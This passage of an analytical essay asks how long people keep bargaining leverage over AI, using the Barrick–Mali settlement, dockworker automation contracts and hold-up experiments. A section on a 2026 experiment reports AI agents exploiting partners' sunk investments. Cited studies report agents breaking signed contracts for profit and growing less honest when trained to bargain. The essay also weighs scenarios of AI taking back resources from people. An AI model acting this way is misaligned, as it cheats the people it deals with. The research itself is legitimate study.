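A recent dispute over gold in Mali followed Vernon's account more closely. The Canadian company Barrick Mining owns 80 percent of the Loulo-Gounkoto complex, and the Malian state owns the rest. The complex produced 723,000 ounces of gold in 2024, which would be worth about $2.2 billion at an illustrative price of $3,000 an ounce.

In 2023, Mali's military-led government introduced a mining code that gave the state a larger share of mining revenue. Africanews reports that Barrick at first refused to adopt it. The government detained and charged four of the company's employees. In January 2025, Barrick's mining complex in Mali stopped operating. According to Mining Technology, the government also seized three tonnes of gold that year, and in June a Malian court put the mines under a provisional administrator. Barrick filed for arbitration at the World Bank's investment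 tribunal, wrote off $1 billion and parted with its chief executive.

The two sides settled in November 2025. Afronomicslaw's *Barrick Mining Corporation v. Republic of Mali* puts the price at about $430 million, or 244 billion CFA francs. Neither side published the details, but people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that it had three parts:

| Part of the settlement | Billion CFA francs | Approximate $ million |
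|---|---|---|
| Cash due within six days of signing | 144 | 254 |
| Tax credits that Barrick gave up | 50 | 88 |
| Payment that Barrick had made in 2024 | 50 | 88 |
| Total | 244 | 430 |

Barrick also withdrew its arbitration claims and, according to Reuters's sources, accepted the 2023 code. In return, Mali dropped the charges, began steps to release the employees, handed back control of the mines and reportedly extended Barrick's permit by ten years. Barrick's shares rose 8.5 percent to a record high.

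Mali clearly worsened Barrick's terms. The company's 2024 payment had not ended the dispute, and Barrick had to accept in full the code it had resisted. But the dispute was also expensive for Mali. At the same price of $3,000, a year without production cost the two owners and the treasury about five times the value of the settlement, before subtracting the running costs they saved. The gold was still in the ground, so some of this income was delayed rather than lost. Even so, Mali would have had little reason to return the mines if it could have run them nearly as well itself.

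Production has recovered slowly. Ecofin Agency (2026), in *Barrick's Mali Gold Complex Rebounds After Shutdown*, put total output at about 190,000 ounces for the first half of 2026. Barrick's share was rising, and at its second-quarter rate the complex would produce about 440,000 ounces a year, three-fifths of the 2024 level. Relations between Barrick and Mali have improved faster. On 25 November 2026, Barrick's new international chief, Sebastiaan Bock, met Mali's prime minister. MiningMX (2026), in *Barrick executive visits Mali in sign of improved relations*, described the visit as a sign of warming ties. Mann (2026), in *Barrick Chief Meets Mali Prime Minister*, reported that Bock promised to respect the 2023 code.

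Mali's government is one of many in Africa seeking better terms. *What resource nationalism means for Africa's miners* (Lünsche, 2026) describes governments rewriting mining codes, demanding larger stakes, scrapping agreements that promised stable terms and sometimes seizing mines. Even Ghana, long the continent's most predictable mining country, has joined them. Investors filed 32 natural-resource cases at the World Bank's tribunal in the first ten months of 2025, the most in a decade. Gold was trading at around $5,000 an ounce when Lünsche wrote, and governments were saying that deals made ten or twenty years earlier no longer felt fair. This fits the oil study's finding about prices and Moran's point that success makes an old concession look too generous.

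High prices have not led every government to act as Mali did. In October 2026, Tanzania renewed Barrick's licenses for the North Mara gold mine for another 15 years (Mishra, 2026, *Barrick secures 15-year licence renewal for Tanzania’s North Mara*). The company and the metal were the same as in Mali, and the price gave Tanzania just as much incentive to reopen terms. The renewal doesn't prove that the terms stayed the same, but Tanzania evidently preferred to keep Barrick operating the mine.

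### How far the record carries over to AI

The investors in these cases ended up with worse terms much more often than they lost everything. They did best when they were cheaper than the alternatives, when they had another customer, when people inside the host country depended on them, or when they had already collected most of their profit. People dealing with AI would have some of these protections but not others.

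Low cost is the factor that applies most directly to human leverage over AI. An AI will keep paying for human work or human-run infrastructure as long as this costs less than a replacement, just as Turkey had more reason to keep the cheaper plants. But a power company can survive on a thin margin because its owners have other income, while people have to live on what they earn, which is the limit in Mohseni's model.

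Collecting early is harder for people than it was for Trakya's owners, who could take their profits out of Turkey, beyond the government's reach. People would have to keep any large advance payment from AI in the same world as the AI, which might later be strong enough to take it back. Early payment would be safer in forms that are difficult to seize, such as medical knowledge people had already put to use, than as land, chips or shares.

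Local allies might be more useful. Mexican businesses lobbied for the foreign car makers because their incomes depended on those companies. If some AI systems, or the companies that run them, earned their income by serving people, they would have a reason to oppose others that tried to cut people off. This would work only while these allies had influence over the others and could not easily switch to other work.

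The oil study suggests watching for windfalls. In the example above, a government seized the field when the price quadrupled for one year. If the price had quadrupled for good, future payments from the company would have been worth 108 to the government, compared with 28 from seizing the field, and it would have left the company alone. By the same reasoning, the danger comes when AI could suddenly take much more than it expects to earn from people later, either because there is briefly more to take or because it will soon stop needing them. Growth in what AI produces with people's help is not dangerous in itself. Political checks made governments more patient in the oil cases, but nobody has yet built comparable checks inside an AI population.

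The averages are also less comforting for people than for companies. A multinational with mines and factories in thirty countries can survive losing one of them, so a loss of 4 or 5 percent of all foreign capital over 17 years is an ordinary business risk. Humanity would be making a single bargain, or a few closely connected ones, and could not offset a failure with profits from elsewhere.

In most of these cases, the stronger side still needed what the weaker side provided. Turkey wanted electricity, and Mali wanted someone to mine its gold. The cases are therefore better evidence about a period in which AI could replace people only by accepting large losses, as Mali could replace Barrick, than about one in which it could replace them without losing anything.

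## Whether workers who settled before mechanization kept their terms

Dockworkers are a closer parallel to people facing AI than multinationals are, because a dockworker usually has only one trade to lose, while a multinational that loses one mine still has others. The parallel is especially close for dockworkers who bargained over machines before most of the machines arrived. In 1960, the union on the Pacific coast of the United States, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, sold employers the freedom to mechanize. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, resisted for longer and made a different bargain.

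### What the Pacific union sold

Since the 1930s, Pacific dockworkers had won rules that slowed the work and spread it among more men. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), these rules limited sling loads of many goods to 2,100 pounds. Cargo that arrived on one pallet had to be moved onto the dock and then onto another pallet before loading. Each hatch usually had eight men, four of whom rested while the other four worked.

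The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union's deal with the employers' association, ended double handling. It let employers use as few as four men in the hold when machines moved the cargo, and kept the old weight limit only where methods had not changed. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employers' number applied until an arbitrator ruled.

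In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million from an earlier agreement, for a total of $29 million. They also agreed not to lay anyone off because of automation. A fully registered man who retired at 65 after 25 years of service would receive $7,920. The fund would top up registered men's pay to the equivalent of 35 hours a week if new machines and methods reduced the available work, but not if an economic slump did.

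This guarantee could cover only a small loss of work. The plan set aside about $2 million a year for it, and if the money ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. At the plan's rate of about $2.86 an hour, $2 million would pay for about 700,000 hours. Figures in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) show that Pacific longshoremen worked 23.8 million hours in 1960, so a year's money could replace only about 3 percent of those hours.

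To protect themselves against strikes, the employers could also deduct up to $13,650 from what they owed for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement, roughly one day's share of the annual payment. As with the late payments in Thomas and Worrall's model, the money still owed gave the workers a reason to keep their word.

### Why Bridges settled early

Harry Bridges, the union's leader, could see how much labor the new methods would save. Unloading 10,000 tons of sugar took 6,650 hours of labor in sacks but 1,000 in bulk, according to IBEW 1245's *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves in an industry* (2017), a history published by a union of utility workers. In 1957, Bridges asked union delegates whether they wanted to continue their "guerrilla resistance" or trade it for specific benefits. He thought employers would stop paying for human muscle once machines were so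 much stronger, and he wanted the men to get what they called a share of the machine.

Keesling describes two other pressures. Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo away from the ports because dock labor was expensive, and the union feared that the government might step in and impose worse terms. Workers' Liberty, a socialist group critical of Bridges, summarizes the case for the deal as the view that it was better to sell control of the work while it would still fetch "a good price" than to lose it later for nothing. Mohseni's advice to people dealing with AI follows much the same reasoning.

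Carlsson reports in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* that more than a third of the members voted against the deal. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a longshoreman, said that one generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited from another. Future dockworkers had no vote on the deal, just as future people would have no vote on an early bargain with AI.

### What the price looked like ten years later

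At first the union seemed to have made a good deal. Shipping boomed in the 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the mass unemployment that the wage guarantee was meant to cover did not come. Carlsson reports that the fund still held $13 million when the agreement ended in 1966, and that the union paid it out to 10,000 full-time men, at about $1,200 each. The next agreement required the employers to pay $34.5 million over five years and raised the retirement payment to $13,000, but it dropped the wage guarantee.

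Containers then arrived in large numbers. The following figures come from Keesling's data, in which a ton of dry bulk cargo counts as a fifth of a ton.

| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Hours worked (million) | Tons per hour | Labor cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $3.31 |

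The members had given up the old guarantee just before they needed it. But it would not have helped much, because hours fell by 7 million a year between 1966 and 1970 and the fund never had enough set aside to replace even 1 million hours.

Imbagliazzo (2001), in *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!*, recalls how this felt to someone who started on the Los Angeles docks in 1966. Men who retired got the bonus and "none of the consequences," while those who stayed wondered whether they would have a job at all. Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, a hostile account of Bridges's leadership, points out that B men, regular workers without full union membership, helped move the cargo that paid for the fund but got nothing from it. They also could not vote on the contracts. Even among full members, 42 percent voted against the 1966 agreement. It lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle, but won in San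 Francisco, where retired members could vote.

The workers may have settled for too little. Carlsson estimates that the first agreement saved the industry about $200 million, so workers received less than 15 percent of the savings through the fund. Keesling puts the labor saved by the late 1970s at nearly $4.1 billion. That figure assumes that employers would have moved as much cargo at 1960 levels of productivity, which is unlikely, but even a tenth of it would be more than six times the $63.5 million promised in the two agreements. The men who kept their jobs also benefited as labor cost per hour rose from $4.13 in 1960 to $15.53 in 1977, well ahead of inflation.

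The union's clearest mistake was to accept a fixed sum for something whose value would grow. AJOT, a shipping trade publication, reports that Pacific container traffic rose from 494,000 tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970. A royalty of $1 a ton would have raised less than $500,000 in 1960 but $8.7 million in 1970, more than the $6.9 million a year the employers were paying. This supports the view that early terms may be the wrong ones, though a payment linked to tonnage, like a mining host's percentage of earnings, would have avoided the mistake without waiting.

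### What the union could win back

In 1971, the union tried to recover some of what it had given up. Three days before the strike, according to a Pacific Maritime Association chronology (2025), the employers offered full members a 35-hour guarantee. The union asked for 40 hours for full members and 35 for B men. The strike closed all 56 Pacific ports on July 1.

The strike lasted 134 days, with a break when a court ordered the men back to work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (1974), the settlement guaranteed 36 hours for full members, one more than the employers had offered, and 18 for B men, who had never had a guarantee before. The employers limited their liability to $5.2 million a year, enough to replace the pay for about 7 percent of the hours worked in 1972. Johnston's article on the strike describes a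 union with little leverage, weakened in part by its own contracts.

One of those contract terms let employers keep skilled men as steady staff instead of taking whoever the union's hiring hall sent. These men knew one company's equipment and worked almost exclusively for that company. The concession resembles those in Fearon's model that weaken a party in the next negotiation. The union fought the term in the strike but won only a limit of 22 days' work a month for each man, which an arbitrator set later.

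The government and the courts then reduced the settlement. A federal pay board cut the first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. In May 1972, three months after the settlement, a federal judge struck down a tax of $1 a ton that employers had agreed to pay on containers packed within 50 miles of a port by outsiders, mostly members of the Teamsters union. In June, another ruling struck down an older clause that reserved some container packing for the dockworkers. Because containers no longer had to be packed at the port, the union's power to close a port could not stop cheaper workers inland from doing the job.

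The dockworkers recovered the lost 30 cents after wage controls ended in 1974. The employers denied that their current contract obliged them to reopen wages. The dockworkers stopped work along the whole coast for one day, and within a week the employers agreed to a 30-cent raise.

### The bargain on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts

The Atlantic union had a container royalty from 1960, a payment per ton for the labor that containers saved. It resisted the containers themselves until 1965, when, Levinson writes in *What's at Stake in the Longshore Negotiations*, it accepted them in return for a guaranteed income for dockworkers who lost work. Its members were no easier to persuade than those on the Pacific coast. Time's *Labor* reported that they rejected what their president had called the best contract in the union's history and struck from Maine to Texas.

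In New York, the plan supplemented a man's wages and unemployment benefits up to a minimum annual income, as Judge Mahoney explained in a 1986 appeals court opinion. By 1969, according to Imbagliazzo, New York dockworkers had a guarantee of 2,080 hours a year, or 40 hours a week, while those on the Pacific coast had none. The Atlantic union had also kept its gang-size rules. Levinson found that a tax on containers was still paying for the guarantee in New York in 2005, decades after the dockworkers had supposedly lost their work.

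The royalty has also survived, though not intact. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that as traffic grew, employers set a tonnage limit and kept half of the royalty on anything above it. If traffic were 50 percent above the limit, the workers would lose a sixth of the full amount. This was a modest obsolescing bargain, because the employers left the royalty in place but kept part of its growth.

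The union got the full royalty back in the contract it negotiated in 2024 and 2025. Its members struck for three days in October 2024 and were due to strike again on January 15, 2025. Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted Longshoremen USMX Reach Tentative Agreement on All Terms* (2025) notes that the two sides settled six days before that date and that automation was the last issue they resolved. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced on February 25 that nearly 99 percent of voting members had approved the contract, which runs until September 30, 2030.

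The contract raises wages by 62 percent over six years. The union's president called it full protection against automation, but FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* describes it as allowing limited automation tied to job guarantees. According to City Journal, employers must hire one more worker for each semi-automated crane they add and may not use fully autonomous cranes. On the Pacific coast, employers have had the right to automate since the 2002 and 2008 contracts, as the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) told the Port of Los Angeles.

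### What kept a term alive

Early settlement, the courts and workers' power to close a port could each explain why some of these terms lasted, but the evidence best supports the third explanation.

| Term | What became of it | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific retirement payment of 1960 | Rose in 1966 | Employers wanted older men to leave |
| Pacific wage guarantee | Lapsed in 1966, returned in 1972 | The union traded it away, then struck |
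| Pacific container tax of 1972 | Ended within months | A court ruled it illegal |
| Pacific raise of 72 cents | Lost 30 cents in 1972, regained 30 in 1974 | Pay controls, then a one-day stoppage |
| Atlantic income guarantee | Still supported New York men in 2005 | The union could close the ports |
| Atlantic container royalty | Partly cut, then restored in 2025 | A strike and the threat of another |

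The Pacific union settled first, but the Atlantic union, which accepted containers five years later, soon had a better guarantee. The comparison is imperfect because the two coasts had different employers and trade. Air Freight News (2023) credits the Pacific agreement with helping the western ports gain traffic, and the growth of Asian trade also helped. AJOT reports that Pacific dockworkers' day-shift earnings were still $1.72 ahead of those on the other coasts in 1970. Early settlement clearly benefited the men who collected their money and retired, since no later contract could take it back. For them, it was right to fix terms while employers still needed them.

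Law and continued dealings protected the workers' terms well while a contract was in force. A joint board of trustees held the Pacific fund, an arbitrator settled disputes, and both sides expected to bargain again. The terms were less secure at renewal, because no court could require the employers to offer them again. This is roughly what the pessimists about promises would predict. Each new contract reflected the two sides' bargaining power at the time, which the union's own concessions had changed.

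The view that the models are wrong about who the parties are explains who gained. The dockworkers were divided into older men who wanted a bonus, younger men who wanted a career, and B men, who had no vote. A union could bargain well for its average member and still fail most of the people who would be working ten years later.

### What dockworkers had that people may lack

The employers remained subject to the law throughout. They could not seize the pension fund or ignore an arbitrator without facing a court stronger than they were. Courts also restrained the union, but the law kept the dispute to wages, hours and jobs. People bargaining with a very powerful AI could not count on an enforcer stronger than the AI.

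A union can also shrink. The Pacific agreements covered about 18,000 workers in 1958 and 13,000 in 1973, and employers eased the change by paying older men to retire. Those men could live on their pensions in an economy that still needed most other people's work. In an economy run by AI, humanity as a whole could retire only if someone kept paying to support it.

The most important difference is that ports still needed some dock labor. Pacific employers used half as many hours in 1977 as in 1960, but each hour moved more than five times as much cargo, so each hour withheld also stopped more than five times as much. Although machines did most of the work, a port could still move almost nothing without dockworkers. In the terms used for AI, the port's independence from human labor had barely risen. A smaller union could therefore still stop most cargo, and its leverage could disappear suddenly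 if machines took over the last few tasks.

The Atlantic union's 2025 terms fit this pattern. They let employers add machines that need a worker but prohibit machines that don't, at least until 2030.

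## Whether AI agents exploit a sunk investment

In all of these disputes, people decided how hard to press their advantage, and they often held back, as the Philippine government did when it kept paying for idle power plants. An AI might not hold back in the same way. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues had two leading AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play the hold-up game with the adapted machine. Each model acted for a company and was told to maximize that company's profit.

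### Five versions of the game

As before, the machine is worth 10 to the buyer, or 22 if the seller spends 8 adapting it (in thousands of dollars). Both sides first decide whether to take part, and then the seller decides whether to adapt the machine. The versions differ in what happens next. Four come from *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?*, a 2011 laboratory experiment by the economists Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, in which each pair of human subjects played once. Yao and colleagues added the version with a non-binding price.

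| Version | What happens after the seller's decision | Does theory predict investment? | Human pairs that invested | Agent pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Buyer offers a price, seller accepts or rejects | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| Non-binding price | The same, but the rules mention 15 as a common price | No | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes through at 15 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
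| Binding option | Buyer may buy at 15, otherwise there is no sale | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | Buyer may buy at 15 or offer its own price instead | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The binding option works because the buyer will pay 15 for a machine worth 22 but not for one worth 10. The seller therefore has to adapt the machine to make the sale, and each side ends up with 7. No court has to determine whether the seller did so, because the buyer's choice depends on it.

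The seller loses this protection if the buyer can let the option lapse and then set the price. The buyer can then offer 1 for the adapted machine, as it could with no contract, so a seller who foresees this does not adapt.

An option contract can lead to efficient investment despite renegotiation when the investment mainly helps the investor, for example by lowering the seller's own costs. *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt, 1995) showed this for an option that lets the seller decide whether to deliver. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Hausch and Che, 1999) examined "cooperative" investments, which directly benefit the other side. It showed that a contract is worth nothing if the investment is purely cooperative and the parties can't rule out renegotiation. Much of what people put into AI is cooperative, since their data and research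 make AI more capable rather than making their own work cheaper.

Other economists have found exceptions. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, shows that contracts are generally valuable again under a different assumption about what the two sides know. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* argues for a different model of a buyer who threatens wasteful action to get a better price, and finds that under that model a buyer's option is enough for efficient investment.

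How long the option lasts also matters. In the game that Yao and colleagues used, the option expires once the buyer declines to use it. If it stayed open, the seller could reject an offer of 1, knowing that the buyer would rather pay 15 for a machine worth 22 than go without. The seller could then count on 15 and would adapt. People negotiating with AI should therefore try to keep the old terms in force until both sides agree on new ones.

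### What the agents did

The experiment used 96 business scenarios, such as fitting a seawater treatment unit to the walls of an aquarium's tanks. In half of them, all the amounts were three times as large. The agents played all five versions of each scenario in three pairings (Opus selling to Sol, Sol selling to Opus, and Sol selling to Sol), for a total of 1,440 games.

The seller adapted the machine in all 288 games with the binding option. It never adapted the machine in the 864 games with no contract, a non-binding price or a renegotiable option. In the other 288 games, which had a fixed price, every buyer refused to sign, expecting an unadapted machine. In a game with a renegotiable option, one seller explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

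People and agents behaved much alike under the binding option, though the agents did slightly better. They differed mainly under the renegotiable option, which protected investment fairly well between people and not at all between agents. The human samples were small, with 43 of 64 pairs (67 percent) investing under the renegotiable option and 22 of 53 without a contract. But the gap between 67 percent for people and zero for agents is too large to be explained by sampling error.

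No seller adapted under the renegotiable option, so the games did not show how a buyer would have treated one that did. Yao and colleagues therefore told other agents, acting as buyers, that the seller had already adapted the machine. Every buyer offered at most 1, even when the machine was worth 66, and none used the option to buy at the agreed price. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that AI agents will exploit a sunk investment. The sellers were right not to adapt, since they would have lost nearly all of the 8.

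### Whether the instructions or the textbooks explain it

To test whether the agents behaved this way only because their instructions told them to maximize profit, Yao and colleagues removed that instruction and reran the games with no contract and with each kind of option. They also dropped the request that sellers estimate their revenue before deciding, which might have prompted the sellers to think like economists. The sellers' investment choices did not change, and buyers still offered almost nothing for an adapted machine.

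This shows that the agents exploit the other side even when they aren't explicitly told to seek profit. But each still acted as a company's sales or purchasing agent, and the rules listed what each side would earn. An agent with a broader goal, such as keeping a supplier in business, might have paid more.

The models could also have been repeating a familiar answer, since textbooks often explain hold-up and the use of options to prevent it. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the usual answer was wrong. In one case, the machine was worth 14 unadapted and 42 adapted, adapting it cost 8, and the option price was 10. The buyer would pay 10 either way, so adapting the machine would waste 8. None of the 48 sellers that faced such a choice adapted the machine.

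In another case, adapting would win the sale at 21 but cost 30. Only nine games of this kind reached the seller's decision, because in the others at least one side declined a contract that would earn it nothing. Opus was the seller in all nine and never adapted. The agents were clearly not following a rule as simple as "adapt when there is an option", but how Sol would behave as the seller in this case remains unknown.

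The last check tested whether agents would invest if they could keep the proceeds. An agent acting for a buyer chose how much to invest before dealing with an automated pricing program. In one scenario, a film studio could raise the value of a contract from 80 to 145 by spending 15, to 167.5 by spending 30, or to 172.5 by spending 45. If the program set the price, it would take all but 0.5 of the value, so the studio should spend nothing. If the studio set the price, the program would accept 0.5, so the studio should spend 30, which would leave it with 137.

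Opus and Sol made the best choice in all 768 of their decisions. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also invested almost nothing when the program set the price. But when they set it themselves, Haiku lost an average of 31.8 and Luna 88.9, out of a possible 137. Luna's losses came mostly from offering far more than necessary. When the instructions spelled out what the program would accept, the two models' losses fell to 5.1 and 37.2, so a large part of the apparent generosity was a mistake. The stronger models made no such mistakes, so people should not rely on AI erring in their favor.

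### Why the human sellers invested

Fairness can explain why some people invest without a contract. They expect a decent buyer to share the gain, or a greedy one to worry that the seller will refuse out of anger. But according to Yao and colleagues, Hoppe and Schmitz argue that fairness cannot explain why more people invested under the renegotiable option. The buyer can set the price in both versions, so people who care only about how the money is divided should invest equally often in both.

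Hoppe and Schmitz's explanation is that people treat a contract as a reference point for what they are owed, an idea Hart and Moore used to compare rigid and flexible terms. Once both sides have signed an option at 15, a seller offered 1 feels cheated of 14. Refusing costs the seller only 1 but costs the buyer 21, so a buyer who expects a refusal has good reason to pay something close to 15.

The seller doesn't need to be sure that the buyer will be fair. Suppose a fair buyer pays 15 for the adapted machine, a ruthless one pays 1, and an unadapted machine sells for 1. Adapting is profitable if the chance of meeting a fair buyer is above 57 percent. An unenforceable contract could therefore raise investment among people just by making buyers more likely to be fair.

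The best evidence that contracts have this effect comes from a different experiment, reported in *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012). In some pairs, the buyer and seller agreed on Wednesday delivery before they knew which day the buyer would need the goods. Delivery was worth 100 to the buyer on the right day and 50 on any other. If the buyer turned out to need the goods on another day, the seller could demand a higher price for switching. Other pairs had no earlier contract but bargained over the same gains, with the same payoffs if they failed to agree.

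Sellers who had signed a contract asked for price increases 45 percent smaller than sellers who had not, and buyers with a contract were more likely to reject an increase of a given size. Contracts had no stronger effect when sellers had competed for them, although Hart and Moore expected competition to make the original price seem fairer. This is mildly encouraging for agreements with AI, which would not be made in a competitive market.

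Some of the other evidence for reference points has a simpler explanation. According to Bartling and Schmidt, Erlei and Reinhold pointed out that buyers who chose a rigid contract in an earlier experiment left the seller almost nothing. Sellers may have been reacting to the buyer's apparent greed or generosity rather than to the terms themselves.

Whichever explanation is right, the agents did not respond in the same way. Neither mentioning 15 as a common price nor signing an option at 15 affected them. The agents acting as sellers accepted low offers, and those acting as buyers expected them to.

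### Whether other AI agents behave this way

Other experiments have found more humanlike behavior. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in several studies, language models rejected low offers, as people often do, unless they were told to act as purely rational maximizers. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons of models and people. GPT-3.5 shared money more fairly than people did in one, and GPT-4 was more coldly rational in another.

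Those two models are several generations old. Yao and colleagues mention a study in which agents prompted to reason harder played the ultimatum game less like humans and more as the theory predicts. AI agents may therefore become less fair as they get better at reasoning, but the comparisons differ too much in their games and prompts to establish a trend.

Agents also break agreements they have signed. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several weeks of payments and deliveries. When their partner cooperated, the agents broke the contract for extra profit in 16 to 90 percent of runs, even when the contract was easy to keep. Direct instructions or institutional incentives not to break the contract reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the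 agents also earned much less.

Developers can therefore make agents more trustworthy, but they have a commercial reason not to. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training agents to bargain for more made them stronger negotiators but less honest. When buyers and sellers trained together, the sellers became aggressive and got better deals, but the two sides gained less in total than untrained agents did.

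### What this means for terms with AI

The agents that played the seller, the role people would have in dealings with AI, protected themselves by not investing. Human sellers often did invest under the renegotiable option, and against the buyers in this experiment they would have received at most 1 and lost at least 7. People used to dealing with other people may make the same mistake with AI by trusting terms that depend on the other side's sense of fairness, such as a promise to renegotiate in good faith or a statement of what share people deserve. Such terms may work between people but fail with agents like these.

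A binding option is safer, but someone has to enforce it by stopping the two sides from trading after it lapses. The rules of the game prevented a second offer, but in real life a buyer who let the option lapse on an adapted machine could still make one, and both sides would gain from a sale at any price between 0 and 22. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse and colleagues studied whether agents can use contracts to commit themselves to cooperation. Yao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that enforceable contracts help, but people may be unable to enforce one against an AI much stronger than they are.

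The option price must also be higher than both the cost of adapting the machine and the unadapted machine's value to the buyer, but lower than the adapted machine's value. If the unadapted machine became worth 16 to the buyer, the buyer would pay the option price of 15 whether or not the seller adapted it, so the seller would stop adapting. AI is likely to change what people's contributions are worth, so a price that protects them today might not protect them in a few years, even if no one renegotiates it.

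### How much one experiment can show

The agents played each game once and were told that the two sides would never meet again, which is the hardest case for trust. According to *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem*, even a simple price contract that would be useless in a single sale can support more investment when the parties deal repeatedly.

The agents were also pursuing assigned goals, so the results are better evidence about companies that use AI to bargain for them than about an AI with its own aims. Such an AI might pay people fairly without any contract if it cared about them, or do worse than offer 1 if it did not. The main results come from only two models, and Opus never played against itself. The human figures come from a separate study with different subjects and incentives.

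No person took part in the agents' games, and people might have refused the offers that the agents accepted. An AI might also fail to expect such refusals. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared models before and after the training that makes them helpful and well behaved. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the models without this training predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The trained models were better at predicting one-off games, where people's choices are closer to what game theory predicts. An AI negotiator that underestimated how readily people retaliate might offer too little and lose deals it wanted. People would then have some leverage because they are willing to walk away from an insulting offer, as long as the AI still needed the deal.

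People may also bargain differently when they know they are facing AI. One experiment in the review of 15 comparisons found that people in a number-guessing game played closer to the theoretical prediction against language models than against other people. If they did the same in a hold-up game, fewer of them would invest on trust. They would lose less to buyers who exploit them, but they would also miss the gains that trust made possible between people.

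## How long AI will depend on people

How long people can wait before setting terms depends on how fast their leverage is shrinking and whether anyone could see it shrink. Someone who expects AI to need people for another fifty years has time to learn more first, but three years would probably be too short.

### What work would be worth after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages in an economy with AGI, where computers could do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power, including physical work through machines they control. In this economy, computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

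Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Output cannot keep growing without bottleneck work unless the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows. Restrepo suggests hospitality, the arts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

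Suppose every product takes one unit of planning and one unit of repair work. Machines use one unit of computing power for each unit of planning, and people can do 100 units of repair work a year. At first, no machine can do repair work. Engineers then discover how to automate it, and each unit takes 9 units of computing power.

| Can machines do repairs? | Computing power | Output | People's total pay | People's share of output | Output without people |
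|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1,100 | 100 | about 100 | about 100% | 0 |
| Yes | 1,100 | 200 | 90 | 45% | 110 |
| Yes | 10,000 | 1,090 | 90 | 8% | 1,000 |
| Yes | 100,000 | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% | 10,000 |

In the top row, most of the computing power sits idle for lack of repairs, so employers bid nearly everything they earn for people who can do repairs. After the discovery, a product made entirely by machines takes 10 units of computing power, so each unit is worth a tenth of a product. A person who does one repair saves 9 units and is worth 0.9 of a product. No employer will pay more than that, because a machine would be cheaper, and competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below it. Wages stay at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, however large the economy becomes, so labor's share of income shrinks as the rest of the economy keeps growing.

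This ceiling also applies to supplementary work. Machines may never take over that work, but only because the people who do it earn too little to be worth replacing.

How soon labor's share would collapse depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker, and nobody knows that for most jobs. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers in 2023 could perform about as many operations per second as 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. To match eight billion brains, computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times, which would take 33 to 46 years at one doubling every two years. If the average job needed only a thousandth of a brain's capacity, it would take 13 to 26 years.

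AGI need not make workers as a group poorer. Restrepo points out that they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so in an efficient market they must earn at least that much in total. But the economy would no longer depend on their work. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

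### Why capability, wages and leverage can move separately

In the lower three rows of the table, machines can do the same tasks and people earn the same pay, but losing people would cut the economy's output by 45 percent in one row and by less than 1 percent in another. If an AI population controlled the computing power, its independence would have risen from 55 to 99 percent with no change in the tasks it could do or in anyone's wages.

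Labor's share of income closely tracks people's loss of leverage only after machines can do every essential task. Before then, it can badly understate their leverage, because a group that earns 2 percent of national income can still halt the economy if nobody else can do its work. The Pacific dockworkers' hours halved, for example, but they could still stop almost all cargo.

Wages can also be high just before leverage disappears. Restrepo describes two paths to full automation. If computing power is the limit, machines take over gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least of it, and total wages rise along the way. If know-how is the limit, workers whose tasks machines can't yet do earn a large premium, which they can lose suddenly when someone discovers how to automate those tasks. In the example, the discovery cuts pay by only a tenth but ends people's power to stop production.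 Powell found that sudden changes are the most likely to make bargaining fail.

### Reasons to expect people to stay useful

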